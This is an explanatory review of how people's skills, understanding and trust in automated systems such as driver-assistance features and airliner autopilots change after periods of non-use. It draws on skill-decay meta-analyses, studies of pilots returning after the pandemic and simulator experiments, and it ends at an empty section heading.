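# How human skill and trust in automated systems change during periods of disuse

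## What can change while a system is not being used

People rarely use an automated system without a break. A pandemic grounds an airline's fleet, a service goes down, an employer bans a chatbot, or someone doesn't need the system for half a year. *The Interaction Gap* (Hunter, Konishi and colleagues) defines an interaction gap as a substantial period between two uses of an automated system. A person who returns after one may have lost some skill, forgotten some of the system's limits, or come to trust it more or less than before. Few researchers have measured these changes directly. Much of the evidence comes from related questions, such as how trained skills fade without practice or how people perform at the moment they lose assistance, and it matters a good deal which of these a study measured.

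A driver might own an old car and hire a newer one twice a year, in April and October. The hire car steers within its lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead, but the driver must watch the road and take over when the automation fails. Many people drive cars with these functions after little preparation. *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) is an online survey of 3,466 drivers by the AAA Foundation, a US traffic-safety research group. Respondents who had recently rented or borrowed a car reported that most of those cars had both functions. A majority had used them, but most had not read about them in the manual, and only a small share had heard anything about them from another person. Uhlving, Høye and Weyde interviewed eight drivers and six industry experts for *How do Car Owners Familiarize and Adapt to Unfamiliar Vehicle Technologies?* and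 similarly concluded that many drivers do not check what assistance an unfamiliar car offers.

By October, five things about the hire-car driver may have changed: operating skill, unaided skill, the mental model of the car, trust in it, and reliance on it. These can change separately and in different directions.

### Skill and understanding

Operating skill is the ability to set up, supervise and correct an automated system. In the hire car, it includes finding the right switch, noticing when the car starts to drift, and taking the wheel smoothly. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes how drivers using FSD, Tesla's partly self-driving software, built this skill. Some learned to press the accelerator when the car hesitated at a junction. One said that taking over "wasn't as scary anymore" after doing it a few times.

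A mental model is a person's understanding of what a system does and where it fails. After long use, one of the same Tesla drivers usually knew "what it's going to do most of the time". This understanding supports operating skill, but the two can fade separately. The hire-car driver may remember that the car hesitates at junctions but fumble for the pedal, or may handle the controls well but forget that the steering fails on roads without lane markings. Drivers' own ratings are a weak measure of how well they understand a system. In the AAA Foundation survey, buyers of new cars rated their understanding of the distance-keeping function at the time of purchase more highly than buyers of used cars did, but the researchers found no such difference when they tested understanding directly.

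Unaided skill is the ability to do the task without the system, which for the hire-car driver means ordinary driving. Performance with assistance can be a misleading guide to this skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with the option of asking an AI for help, then alone again. In the last phase, those who had asked for help got 3.42 items right per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, and they were slower than they had been with the AI. Participants chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have asked more often. The experiment also measured the effect of removing help, not the effect of time away from the task.

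Time away from a system can preserve or even restore unaided skill if the person keeps doing the task without it. *AI as Teammate* (2026), an analysis of medical training, describes deskilling as the gradual loss of a skill through repeated delegation of the task to an AI. In principle, the remedy is to resume the practice that delegation displaced. The hire-car driver does this by driving by hand between April and October. A pilot whose airline has grounded the fleet flies neither with the autopilot nor without it, and can lose both kinds of skill.

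Skill decay is the loss of a trained skill over a period without practice, and the retention interval is the time between the last practice and the test. Relearning is regaining a faded skill, which is usually faster than learning it the first time. A refresher is a short practice, test or mental rehearsal that keeps or restores a skill. Some medical educators use "refresher" more narrowly. *Acquiring and Maintaining Technical Skills Using Simulation* reserves the term for very intensive training after competence has been lost, and calls light, frequent practice "maintenance training".

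According to *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026), professionals may not know how much their skills have declined and often play down the loss, which is a reason to test returning users as well as ask them. *Surgery and technical skill decay*, a review of research on surgeons, reports that different parts of surgical skill fade at different speeds and that studies have not established a precise interval after which decay begins.

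### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. It distinguishes trust from reliance, which is how often a person uses the system and accepts its output. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a system shape an attitude, which shapes an intention, but people act on that intention only if circumstances allow. A driver who trusts the lane steering may still leave it off because the trip is short and setting it up is a nuisance. Self-confidence also matters, since people who rate their own ability highly and trust the system little tend to choose manual control. Six months of driving by hand could therefore lower the hire-car driver's reliance without changing their trust.

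Trust and reliance can also diverge during continuous use. *Can Computing Systems Eventually Disappear?* (2026), a long-term study of people who manage diabetes with computing systems, concludes that a patient's trust can remain appropriate while the patient checks the system less and less.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can currently do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. A change in either trust or capability can create a mismatch. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) points out that software updates can alter a vehicle's competence, so a driver whose trust was about right in April may trust the car too much or too little in October, even if their level of trust has not changed.

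A hire company should worry most about drivers who trust the system as much as before but have lost some of their skill in operating it. They switch it on as readily as in April and are slower to catch its mistakes.

*What Are We Measuring?* (Khan, 2026) distinguishes attachment to a robot from trust in it. It cites a follow-up in which 18 of 19 families had kept a children's reading robot four years after a trial, although the children had outgrown it. A user who returns to a machine may still be fond of it but doubt that it works.

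### Pauses, gaps and the layers of trust

Hunter and colleagues distinguish an interaction gap from a pause within one session, which they call a transition gap. In their driving-simulator experiment, the pauses between drives lasted two or three minutes and the interaction gap lasted a week. They set no minimum length for an interaction gap, and probably no single minimum would be sensible, because a month is a long time to be away from a car one drives daily but a short time for a system one uses only in winter.

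Hoff and Bashir, in a 2015 review that Hunter and colleagues draw on, divided trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's tendency to trust automation, whatever the system or setting. Situational trust depends on the circumstances of a particular use, such as fog or heavy traffic. Learned trust comes from a person's evaluation of the system. The person brings initial learned trust to an encounter, while dynamic learned trust changes during it. In *More Than a Feeling* (2021), Miller, Kraus and colleagues applied these layers to people meeting a household robot and counted a system's reputation among the things that can inform learned trust.

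Initial learned trust is the trust the hire-car driver has in October before driving off. It may now be based less on the driver's experience in April and more on what the driver has heard since. Hearsay can strongly affect how people respond to a system. People respond more slowly to warnings from a system that gives false alarms, but Lee and See describe an experiment in which gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted this slowing. While away, the driver cannot check such hearsay against the car's behaviour, which Lee and See regard as the main source of trust.

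A person's disposition to trust may also matter more after a long period of disuse. Lee and See report that it matters most when a situation is ambiguous, and less as a relationship develops. It is still unclear whether disuse reverses that development, and the one-week driving experiment is an early test of this.

### Two meanings of "disuse"

In older writing on automation, "disuse" implies fault. Parasuraman and Riley, in an influential 1997 paper, used the word for the "neglect or underutilization of automation" and named false alarms as a common cause. Their definition covers a driver who uses a hire car every day but keeps the lane steering off because it once reacted to a shadow. It doesn't cover the grounded pilot, who hasn't neglected the system.

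"Disuse" can also mean a period without use, whatever the reason, and that is its meaning from here on. The grounded pilot's eighteen months away are disuse in this sense. Under-use can lead to disuse, since someone who distrusts a system may stay away from it for a year. Confusingly, writing on deskilling, including *AI as Teammate*, applies "disuse" to the human skill, which lies idle because the person is using the system all the time.

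### Measuring a gap

A study of a gap in use needs a measurement at the end of the last use, another on return before any new use, and a comparison group that kept using the system. Researchers have often left out the measurement on return. Hunter and colleagues give the example of Beggiato and Krems, who in 2013 had drivers complete three simulator trials, 7 to 24 days apart, with adaptive cruise control, which manages the distance to the car ahead. Beggiato and Krems measured trust before and after the first trial but only after the second and third, so any change in trust between trials can't be separated from the effect of the next drive.

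The invented scores below, on a trust scale from 1 to 7, show how much can go missing.

| Driver | End of last use | On return, before any use | After a new session | Real change over the gap | Apparent change without the return score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 6 | −2 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 4 | +2 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0 | −2 |

A trust score taken when a driver returns, before the first drive, separates changes during the break from changes caused by that drive. Driver A's trust stayed the same throughout. Driver B lost trust during the break and regained it in one smooth drive. Driver C left distrustful after a fault, became less distrustful over the months away, and then met the fault again. Without the return score, all three look equally stable. Driver D returned with trust intact, but it fell after a bad drive. Without the return score, that fall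 would be wrongly attributed to the break.

Researchers can also miss a loss of skill, because relearning can be so quick. Schildt, Pohjola and colleagues (2026), in *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, tested 25 medical students who had taken an eight-hour course in stitching under magnification a year earlier. The median time for the test task had risen from 28.5 minutes to 34.1, and median errors from 42 to 56. When the students tried again after a rest of about five minutes, their speed had returned to its post-training level, but the quality of their work had not. If the researchers had recorded only the second attempt, they would have concluded that a year off had not slowed the students. The figures may exaggerate the decay somewhat, because the students had warmed up with six stitches before the original tests but had no warm-up on return.

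A comparison group that keeps using the system helps account for changes that disuse didn't cause. Over six months, drivers may read about a crash or get used to filling in the questionnaire, and people who never stopped will do the same. Joosten, Hillemans and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of continuous at-home training of minimally invasive surgical skills*, gave 38 medical students, doctors and doctoral researchers two weeks of training in keyhole surgery tasks, then randomly assigned them to practise at home every two weeks or not at all. Six months later, the median time for a suture had risen from 196 seconds to 309 in the group that stopped and fallen from 218 to 189 in the group that carried on. The group that stopped had therefore slowed by 113 seconds compared with its own earlier median, and by 142 seconds relative to the change in the group that kept practising.

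In the no-practice group, 17 people broke the protocol by rehearsing the suture before the three-month test, and 18 did so before the six-month test, so the true loss of skill was probably larger than measured. Both surgical studies tested manual skill without an automated system, so only their method and their findings about trained skills in general are relevant to automation.

Studies of trust rarely meet this standard fully. Hunter and colleagues measured trust before and after a one-week gap but had no group that kept driving during it. They also describe an eight-week study in which Hartwich and colleagues found no significant change in trust between the end of a simulator session and the start of a drive in a real automated car. That result cannot isolate the effect of the gap because the vehicle also changed.

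In a deactivation experiment, researchers pick users at random to give up a technology for a set time and compare them with users who keep it. Across all these studies, researchers measure results in seconds, errors or questionnaire points, which can't be compared directly. They therefore divide the change in the average score by the standard deviation of the scores. If a group's average falls from 70 to 65 on a test with a standard deviation of 10, its score has fallen by half a standard deviation.

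## How fast unused skills fade across 457 reports

The broadest estimate of how quickly people lose unused skills comes from *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin* that pooled 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. Each effect size is the change in a group's average score between the end of training and the test after the break, in standard deviation units. Accuracy fell by 0.08 units for each month without use, while speed and scores that mix speed with accuracy each fell by 0.06. People had lost half of what they gained in training after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for mixed scores.

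These studies tested people before and after a gap in practice, but on hands-on skills in general, not on the use of automated systems. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), a dissertation that reports a slightly larger version of the dataset, describes the method. Tatel and a team of assistants screened 20,379 sources and kept studies in which adults practised a physical task, such as putting a golf ball or inserting a breathing tube, and took two objective tests at least a day apart. Reciting the steps of a procedure did not count as a physical task. In about a tenth of the accuracy results, people had some chance to practise between the tests.

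### A six-month gap, worked through

Tatel fitted a straight line to each of the three sets of results, relating the size of the loss to the length of the gap. The slope is the loss that each further month adds, and the intercept is the loss at a gap of zero. All three lines start with a loss, even though nobody has had time to forget at that point, so multiplying the monthly rate by the number of months underestimates the total loss.

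| Type of score | Loss at the start of the line | Further loss per month | Predicted loss at six months | Average gain from training | Half of the gain lost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 1.49 | 6.5 months |
| Speed | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.52 | 1.89 | 13 months |
| Mixed | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.96 | 2.47 | 11 months |

Suppose a class of trainee crane operators averages 70 on an accuracy test at the end of a course, with a standard deviation of 10, and then doesn't use a crane for six months. The predicted loss is an intercept of 0.25 standard deviations plus 0.08 for each month, which comes to 0.73 (0.72 before rounding), or about 7 points, so the class should average about 63 on its return. If the course raised accuracy by the usual 1.49 standard deviations, the trainees started at about 55 and have now lost roughly half of the 15 points they gained. A trainee who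 finished the course with an average score would now score lower than about three-quarters of the class did then.

The half-loss times in the 2025 article make sense only if the intercept is included. Based on the slope alone, people would take about nine months to lose half of their accuracy gain and about 21 months to lose half of a mixed gain.

It is less clear what the intercept represents. People may forget a good deal in the first days or weeks and more slowly after that, in which case a straight line fitted to the data would start low. Or they may just need to warm up. Tatel compared the last trial of training, when people were already warmed up, with the first trial on return, so a few minutes of practice might remove part of the difference. The difference would still matter to someone who has to get the task right the first time.

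The straight line is a compromise. Tatel also tried curves, which fitted the accuracy data better but implied that skill would at some point rise as the gap grew longer. The line can't hold indefinitely either, because it reaches a complete loss of the accuracy gain at about 15 months and then keeps falling, which would mean that people forget more than the course taught them.

Results also varied widely around the averages. The length of the gap accounted for only about 14% of the real differences between accuracy results, and about 5% of those between speed results. A manager could use the monthly rates to decide roughly when to start worrying about a skill, but they would poorly predict how a particular worker will do.

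Tatel also found that accuracy fell faster on artificial laboratory tasks than on real-world tasks, by an extra 0.11 units a month. People kept complex skills better than simple ones, most clearly on mixed scores, but the real-world tasks also tended to be the complex ones, so it is hard to tell whether realism or complexity mattered. Occasional chances to practise slowed the loss of accuracy by 0.06 units a month, a large effect compared with the average loss of 0.08, but made no clear difference to speed.

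Long gaps are still rare in this literature. Of the 493 gaps in Tatel's main dataset, 44% were shorter than a week and only 29 were longer than six months. The six-month figure therefore rests on far less evidence than the number of reports suggests, and estimates for gaps longer than a year rest on even less.

### The 1998 estimate

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) produced the best-known earlier estimate in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, using 189 results from 53 articles. Unlike the 2025 analysis, they included mental skills as well as manual ones. They estimated almost no loss immediately after training and a loss of 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year.

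The detailed results are much more uneven than the steady decline this suggests. The table below compares them with Tatel's attempt to repeat the 1998 analysis using only studies of hands-on skills published by 1998. Negative numbers are losses.

| Length of gap | All skills (Arthur and colleagues) | Number of results | Accuracy in hands-on skills (Tatel) | Number of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
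| Less than a day | +0.02 | 3 | – | – |
| 1–7 days | −1.01 | 89 | −0.13 | 91 |
| 8–14 days | −1.52 | 13 | −0.75 | 9 |
| 15–28 days | −0.93 | 19 | −0.66 | 14 |
| 29–90 days | −0.65 | 33 | −0.71 | 67 |
| 91–180 days | −1.39 | 7 | −0.18 | 2 |
| 181–365 days | −1.03 | 11 | −1.12 | 6 |
| More than a year | −1.27 | 3 | −2.51 | 7 |

In the 1998 data, people tested within the first week had lost as much skill as people tested after six months to a year. The figure for more than a year is closer to 1.3 than 1.4 and comes from three results. Each row describes different people doing different tasks, so the column does not show how any one person's skill faded over time. Tatel suspects that artificial memory tasks, such as learning lists of nonsense syllables, explain much of the early loss, because people doing hands-on tasks lost very little in the first week.

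Arthur and colleagues also describe the loss after a year misleadingly, saying the average person was "performing at less than 92%" of the earlier level. A fall of 1.4 units means that the average person on return scores lower than about 92% of people who have just finished training. It doesn't measure what percentage of the skill is left.

The 1998 finding most relevant to automation is that performance declined more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones, by an average of 1.15 units against 0.75. Arthur and colleagues counted a task as cognitive if it depended on perception, problem solving or decisions, as most of the work of supervising a machine does. But they averaged across gaps of every length, and the cognitive tasks may have had longer gaps. The cognitive category also included the nonsense syllables.

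They also left out studies in which people rehearsed in their heads during the gap. Some earlier researchers had expected cognitive skills to last longer because people can rehearse them anywhere. A 2013 meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues, which Tatel summarises, included only tasks resembling real work and again found that people retained physical skills better than cognitive ones. It also found that people generally retained complex skills better than simple ones. Supervising software is both cognitive and complex, so the first finding suggests that the skill fades faster and the second that it fades more slowly.

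### A test on return is also practice

Some of the first researchers on forgetting experimented on themselves. Hill, for example, learned to type through five months of daily practice, then tested how quickly he regained the skill after 25 years and again after 50, when he was past 80. In these early studies, people usually fell short of their old performance at first but relearned quickly. Like the microsurgery students, they began to recover the skill as soon as the test started, so a longer test shows less forgetting.

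Tatel used only the first trial on return wherever a report gave it, but many reports gave a single score for the whole session. This may help explain why people did better on return than at the end of training in 378 of the dissertation's 1,352 results, even though people do not usually improve without practice. Of those 378 results, 122 followed gaps of more than a week.

Relearning during the test and unreported practice during the gap are two likely reasons. People may also approach a task differently, for instance by slowing down to avoid mistakes. In 16 of the 122 cases, the same study found that the other measure, speed or accuracy, had got worse. A researcher who measured only returning users' speed or only their accuracy could mistake a change in caution for a change in skill.

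In *Retention of Manual Control Skills in Multi-Axis Tracking Tasks* (2020), Wijlens, Zaal and Pool tried to separate forgetting from relearning. At Delft University of Technology, they taught 38 novices to control a simulated airliner with a sidestick, correcting unpredictable errors in pitch (nose up or down) and roll (wings tilting). Each novice completed 100 90-second runs over four days. They used novices because working pilots could not stop flying for an experiment.

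They then divided the novices into three groups of similar ability. One group returned for testing only after six months, another after three and six months, and the last after two, four and six months. The tests before six months had only five runs each, to minimize relearning.

Each group's first test on return gives the cleanest measure of forgetting, because nobody had practised since training. Since the end of training, the average error had grown by 0.19 degrees in pitch, from about 1.3 degrees, and by 0.58 degrees in roll, from about 1.8. People who had been away for two months had lost about as much as those away for six. Wijlens and colleagues concluded that skill drops quickly in the first months and then levels off, although they had predicted that it would hold up at first and then fall faster and faster.

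An early drop like this would help explain why Tatel's lines start with a loss. But with 12 or 13 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between two months and six, so it is weak evidence about the exact shape of the decline.

The final test, at six months, lasted 25 runs and showed how quickly people relearned. Wijlens and colleagues described learning as the percentage of the gap between a person's current and best performance that closes with each run. In pitch, the group that had been away for the full six months closed about 6% of the gap per run during the original training and about 23% on return. At those rates, closing half the gap took about ten runs the first time and fewer than three runs, or roughly four minutes, the second time.

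Averaging scores over a long test can hide what people forgot. On the curve that Wijlens and colleagues fitted to this group, the average pitch error on return after six months began at about 1.44 degrees and settled at 1.18. The average over all 25 runs works out at about 1.23, slightly better than the 1.25 the group had reached at the end of training. A researcher who recorded only that average would have concluded that the group had forgotten nothing.

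At six months, the tracking of the group with two earlier tests was not significantly worse than at the end of training. The group did not relearn faster than it had first learned, probably because it had little to regain. These results are not good evidence that the short tests preserved the skill, because the differences between the groups were not significant and the group with one earlier test did worst.

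Arthur, Naber and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition*, found that even a single short exercise can hide a large loss of skill. They trained 81 students, in 27 teams of three, on a computer simulation of an explosion on an oil rig. In missions of up to ten minutes, the students directed workers, helicopters and boats to rescue survivors and shut off valves. Each student ran one kind of unit in team missions and all of them in individual missions. The students trained for five hours over two days and returned an average of 73 days later.

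Working alone, they averaged 141 out of 600 points at the end of training, 86 on their return, and 162 by their third session back. The last score was higher than the one at the end of training, so they were still learning when the gap began, and some of the apparent relearning was probably new learning.

How far team scores fell after the break depended on whether the members played alone first. Teams that went straight into a team mission scored 93 points less than at the end of training, while teams whose members had each just played one individual mission scored only 35 points less. Those ten minutes of practice had apparently removed more than half of the loss. Playing a team mission first did not help individual scores, which fell by about 54 points either way. This makes sense, because a student playing alone practises every role, while a student in a team practises only one.

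Arthur and colleagues see this as good news for trainers, since a little individual practice can restore much of a team's performance. Researchers should also consider how the order of their tests may affect the results. The comparison is between different teams, 17 tested in one order and only 10 in the other, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

The individual loss is about 0.71 standard deviations. Tatel's line for mixed scores predicts 0.72 for a gap of that length, though the close match may be partly luck. In an earlier experiment that Arthur and colleagues describe, people lost only 0.11 standard deviations after eight weeks away from another complex command simulation. Neither the Delft experiment nor the oil-rig study had a comparison group that kept practising throughout.

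### What the pooled figures leave out

The 2025 meta-analysis includes only skills with a motor component, so its figure of 0.08 units a month can't be taken as the rate at which people forget how to supervise software or instruct a chatbot. Typing a request to a chatbot takes finger movements, but someone returning after six months is more likely to have forgotten how to phrase the request or which kinds of answer need checking. Likewise, the hire-car driver needs the motor skill of taking the wheel and also the non-motor knowledge of where the lane steering fails.

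Neither meta-analysis gives a separate rate for supervising an automated system. The oil-rig simulation comes closest to this, because the students gave orders through a screen and had to keep track of several units at once. But they had no automated adviser to check for mistakes, and a second monitor showed them a guide to the task throughout, which many returning users would not have.

The pooled figures also describe people who had only recently learned a skill. Tatel notes that few people practise enough in training for a skill to become automatic, and people seem to retain a skill better if they keep practising after becoming competent. In the Delft experiment, the novices mastered pitch sooner than roll, so they had more practice at pitch after their scores levelled off, and they lost less of their skill at it. An airline pilot with thousands of hours of flying may therefore lose less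 skill in six months than a student with two and a half hours in a simulator.

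## Airline pilots who returned after the pandemic

In 2020, airlines grounded much of their fleets, and pilots with thousands of hours of experience stopped flying highly automated aircraft. Worldwide flight operations were down by 70.6% in May, the worst month (General Aviation News, 2021). Some pilots were away for a few months and others for nearly two years.

The most detailed evidence on gaps of this length comes from a later simulator experiment for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation. Lubold, Finseth and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Skill Degradation*, tested 24 airline pilots. Eight met the FAA's rule on recent flying, eight had last flown an airliner 6 to 12 months earlier, and eight 12 to 24 months earlier. Half of each group flew a simulated Airbus A320 and half a simulated Boeing 737.

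Most of these pilots were probably not returning from a pandemic furlough. Data collection ended in December 2023, and the groups who had stopped flying had average ages between 60 and 65.5. US airlines cannot employ pilots over 65, so many had probably retired. The experiment measured the effect of a gap in airline flying, but not the gap caused by the pandemic.

### What pilots forgot after a year or two

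Each pilot flew from Phoenix to Los Angeles in seven scenarios, starting with the flight papers and ending with the landing. A qualified pilot working with the researchers sat in the right-hand seat and monitored. After each scenario, the researchers asked the participants what they were thinking and why they acted as they did. The researchers then compared these answers with video and, where usable, simulator data.

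All 24 pilots made a stable approach and landed. The clearest losses were in their knowledge of the flight management system (the computer that holds the planned route) and the autoflight systems (which steer the aircraft and control its thrust). The eight pilots who had been away for 12 to 24 months often knew what information they wanted but not which page of the computer displayed it. Six of them did not first check the loaded route by themselves, whereas pilots with more recent experience tended to do so. Several pilots said they had forgotten their "flows", the memorized sequences in which pilots check and set the cockpit.

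Three of the eight pilots took off without switching on the flight director, which shows the pilot how to steer to follow the planned path. One noticed within seconds. The other two took 10 to 15 seconds to work out what was wrong and then could not find the switch. A fourth pilot pressed two wrong buttons before finding the one that fully engaged the autopilot.

One of the pilots who had forgotten the flight director then struggled with the autopilot's modes while the aircraft slowed down. Unable to work out the problem, the pilot switched off the automation and flew by hand, using manual skill to make up for the lost skill in operating it.

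| | Flying regularly | Away 6–12 months | Away 12–24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took off without the flight director | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Entered a holding pattern incorrectly | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Average altitude when engaging the autopilot, A320 | 2,475 ft | 3,135 ft | 1,675 ft |
| Average altitude when engaging the autopilot, 737 | 3,825 ft | 5,875 ft | 3,725 ft |
| Flew a stable approach | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

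If time away made no difference, the chance that all three flight-director omissions would fall in the longest-absent group would be only about 3%. This evidence is weaker because the researchers also compared the groups on many other measures, which made it more likely that at least one difference this large would appear by chance.

Pilots remembered general knowledge better than specific numbers. They still understood how weight and weather affect an aircraft, and they remembered the terrain around Phoenix and the traffic patterns at Los Angeles. When air traffic control asked for a climb of 4,000 feet in two minutes, some pilots correctly worked out that they were climbing too slowly. They knew that reducing airspeed would steepen the climb, but couldn't remember how slowly they could safely fly.

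Lubold and colleagues also concluded that pilots away for 12 to 24 months gathered and combined information slightly less often. During the climb, for example, they adjusted their speed less frequently than pilots who flew regularly, and they took five to eight seconds longer to act on the request. These delays did little harm on a routine flight, and every pilot later met the altitude limits on the descent. The researchers did not simulate equipment failures, so they could not tell whether the delays would matter in an emergency.

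Some mistakes had causes other than time away. Half of the pilots incorrectly programmed a holding pattern, the loop an aircraft flies while waiting to land. Pilots who had been away longest did no worse than those who were flying regularly, which suggests many pilots had never known the procedure well or seldom used it. Three pilots discovered their mistake only when the researchers asked how they had checked the entry.

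Time away may also have changed how much pilots relied on the automation. Those away for 6 to 12 months flew by hand the longest after take-off, and said they wanted the practice and felt capable. Those away for 12 to 24 months said they were less confident and engaged the autopilot early to keep the aircraft stable, although some of them had partly forgotten how to operate the automated systems. The averages only weakly support this, because the 737 pilots who had been away longest engaged the autopilot only 100 feet lower than those flying regularly, and individual pilots differed by thousands of feet.

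Speed also didn't reliably show what pilots had forgotten. The 737 pilots who had been away took about nine minutes longer to set up the cockpit and brief the departure. The A320 pilots showed no significant difference in time, but those away longest left subjects such as terrain, weather and abandoned take-offs out of their briefings.

### How far to trust the comparison

The pilots who had stopped flying also differed from the others in age and experience. Among the Boeing 737 pilots, those still flying averaged 48 years old and those away longest averaged 65, so age may explain some of the slowness. The absent pilots had also flown more hours in their careers, which may have protected their skills. Eleven of the 24 pilots flew outside the airlines, in general aviation, so some of the absent pilots may have kept up their hand-flying in small aircraft but had no chance to use an airliner's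 flight management system. This could make basic flying skills look more durable than they are.

Lubold and colleagues retested 11 of the absent pilots five months later. The pilots had done no airline flying in between, and several had got worse. Some forgot displays they had used in the first test. Two forgot to arm the system that captures the landing path, and one abandoned a landing after realizing the aircraft was not ready for it. The A320 pilots took an average of 5.6 minutes longer to review the flight papers and charts.

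The pilots who were still flying did not take the second test, so it is hard to know how much of this change came from further time away. The first test had also given the absent pilots some practice. Four of the six who had programmed the holding pattern incorrectly did it correctly the second time, apparently because they remembered the first test.

One result from the retest is unreliable because Lubold and colleagues made an arithmetic error. Air traffic control asked for a climb from 26,000 to 32,000 feet in three minutes, and the researchers say that three of the five pilots who accepted miscalculated the required rate. The climb is 6,000 feet, which requires 2,000 feet a minute, but the researchers calculated it as 5,000 feet, at 1,666 feet a minute. If they marked the pilots against their own figure, some of the answers they counted as wrong may have been correct.

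The experiment is good evidence that experienced pilots can forget how to operate automation and still be able to land, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens or how many months it takes.

### Pilots' own accounts and reported errors

Much of the evidence on pilots who returned from furlough comes from their own accounts. Bennett (2022), in *Flight Crew Furloughs*, surveyed members of the British Air Line Pilots Association, a trade union, in March and April 2022. Of the 223 who responded, 61 reported no period of furlough or reduced pay. Up to 162 others rated their first duty after their first such period, in an aircraft or a simulator, on a scale from 1 (unsatisfactory) to 10 (satisfactory). The median was 8, and 14 pilots gave themselves 4 or less. Those 14 were about 9% of the group if all 162 answered, or somewhat more if some skipped the question.

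The low scorers described problems similar to those in the FAA experiment. A first officer furloughed for four months said that setting up the cockpit took about five times as long as before. The pilot kept reverting to old procedures but felt normal again within about ten duties. A captain with 25 years' experience, away for nine months, missed small things and needed at least six flights to feel more comfortable. The one pilot who chose a score of 1 had found a simulator check extremely difficult after two years without flying, but "got a lot better very quickly". These accounts fit the fast relearning seen in laboratory studies, although they describe how pilots felt rather than how well they flew.

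One captain had a simulator session every 30 days through a 17-month furlough and still felt "behind the aircraft" on returning. The captain blamed a lack of real flights and the fear of making a mistake while the airline was cutting jobs. Worry and lack of practice may both have affected performance, and a self-rating can't separate their effects.

The survey is a poor basis for estimating how many pilots had lost skill. Members chose whether to answer, and those with a grievance may have been more eager to respond. The median rating for morale was 8 before the pandemic and 5 afterwards. Bennett also grouped pay cuts with furlough, and one of the 14 low scorers had worked full-time in management throughout. Some respondents were recalling a duty from almost two years earlier.

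Pilots may also overrate themselves. Lubold and colleagues found that some pilots' accounts of what they had done in the simulator were inaccurate. One who had been away for more than a year realized that they "had the comfort and confidence but not the performance". The median of 8 therefore doesn't show that most British pilots returned with their skills intact.

Rajee Olaganathan, a researcher at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University in the US, studied pilots' errors rather than their self-assessments. According to General Aviation News, Olaganathan found 50% more pilot errors after the 2020 shutdown and was surprised by how much skill pilots had lost so quickly. The percentage alone does not show how strong the evidence is, because an increase from two errors to three is 50%, as is one from 200 to 300.

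Counts of errors that pilots report themselves have a further weakness. Once people throughout aviation were worrying about rusty pilots, a pilot who made a mistake was probably more likely to report it and to blame a lack of practice. The 50% figure is a reason to look for a problem, but it can't establish how much more dangerous flying had become.

Whitley and Kotoky (2021), in *Pilots haven’t flown in months, and they’re making mistakes*, described a pilot who forgot to start the second engine after returning from sick leave for COVID-19 and had to abort the take-off. Another, approaching to land after a seven-month layoff, realized almost too late that the landing gear was still up. Both had missed a step in a familiar sequence, as the pilots without flight directors had. Pilots who fly every week sometimes miss steps too, and journalists tend to choose the most alarming examples.

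### Pilots who never stopped flying

Pilots can also lose practice while working full-time, because the automation does so much of the flying. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation, so they measured how pilots performed without assistance, not after time away.

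The pilots had mostly kept their manual flying skills. On the arrival, with the autopilot and flight director both off, they left the assigned course on only one of 48 occasions, although just two of the 16 said they practised this way even sometimes. They were less precise in the busiest phase, when they had to abandon an approach and climb away. They strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed on 14 of 64 occasions while flying this phase by hand.

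The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Casner and colleagues took away the flight management computer and asked them to navigate by radio beacons. All but one of the 16 pilots could tune the beacon, but seven misjudged the point where they had to abandon the approach, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one completed the task without error. None had been practising this kind of navigation.

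The pilots also had trouble when instruments failed and the researchers had secretly disabled the warnings. All 16 noticed that something was wrong with an altimeter, but 12 still strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude.

Casner and colleagues suspected that pilots could preserve these mental skills by closely following what the automation was doing. During the flights, they asked pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the task. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. This fits their suspicion, but pilots who are weaker at navigation may also be more inclined to let their minds wander. The researchers had no earlier scores for these pilots, so they could not measure how much skill each had lost.

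In a much older experiment, reported in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, kept them from flying for four months and then tested them again. According to Casner and colleagues, the pilots still controlled the aircraft well, but their memory for procedures and their mental calculations had deteriorated. Hand skills therefore seem to outlast mental ones both when pilots stop flying and when they leave the work to automation.

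However, working pilots and pilots who stop flying lose different mental skills. Working pilots use the flight management computer every day and forget how to navigate without it, while pilots who stop flying forget how to operate it. Someone returning from a long furlough could have both problems, because they may not have practised navigating without the computer for years before the grounding. The A320 pilot who switched off the automation still had a working map display and a colleague to help. Without the map, flying by hand might have been a much poorer fallback.

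### What three landings can test

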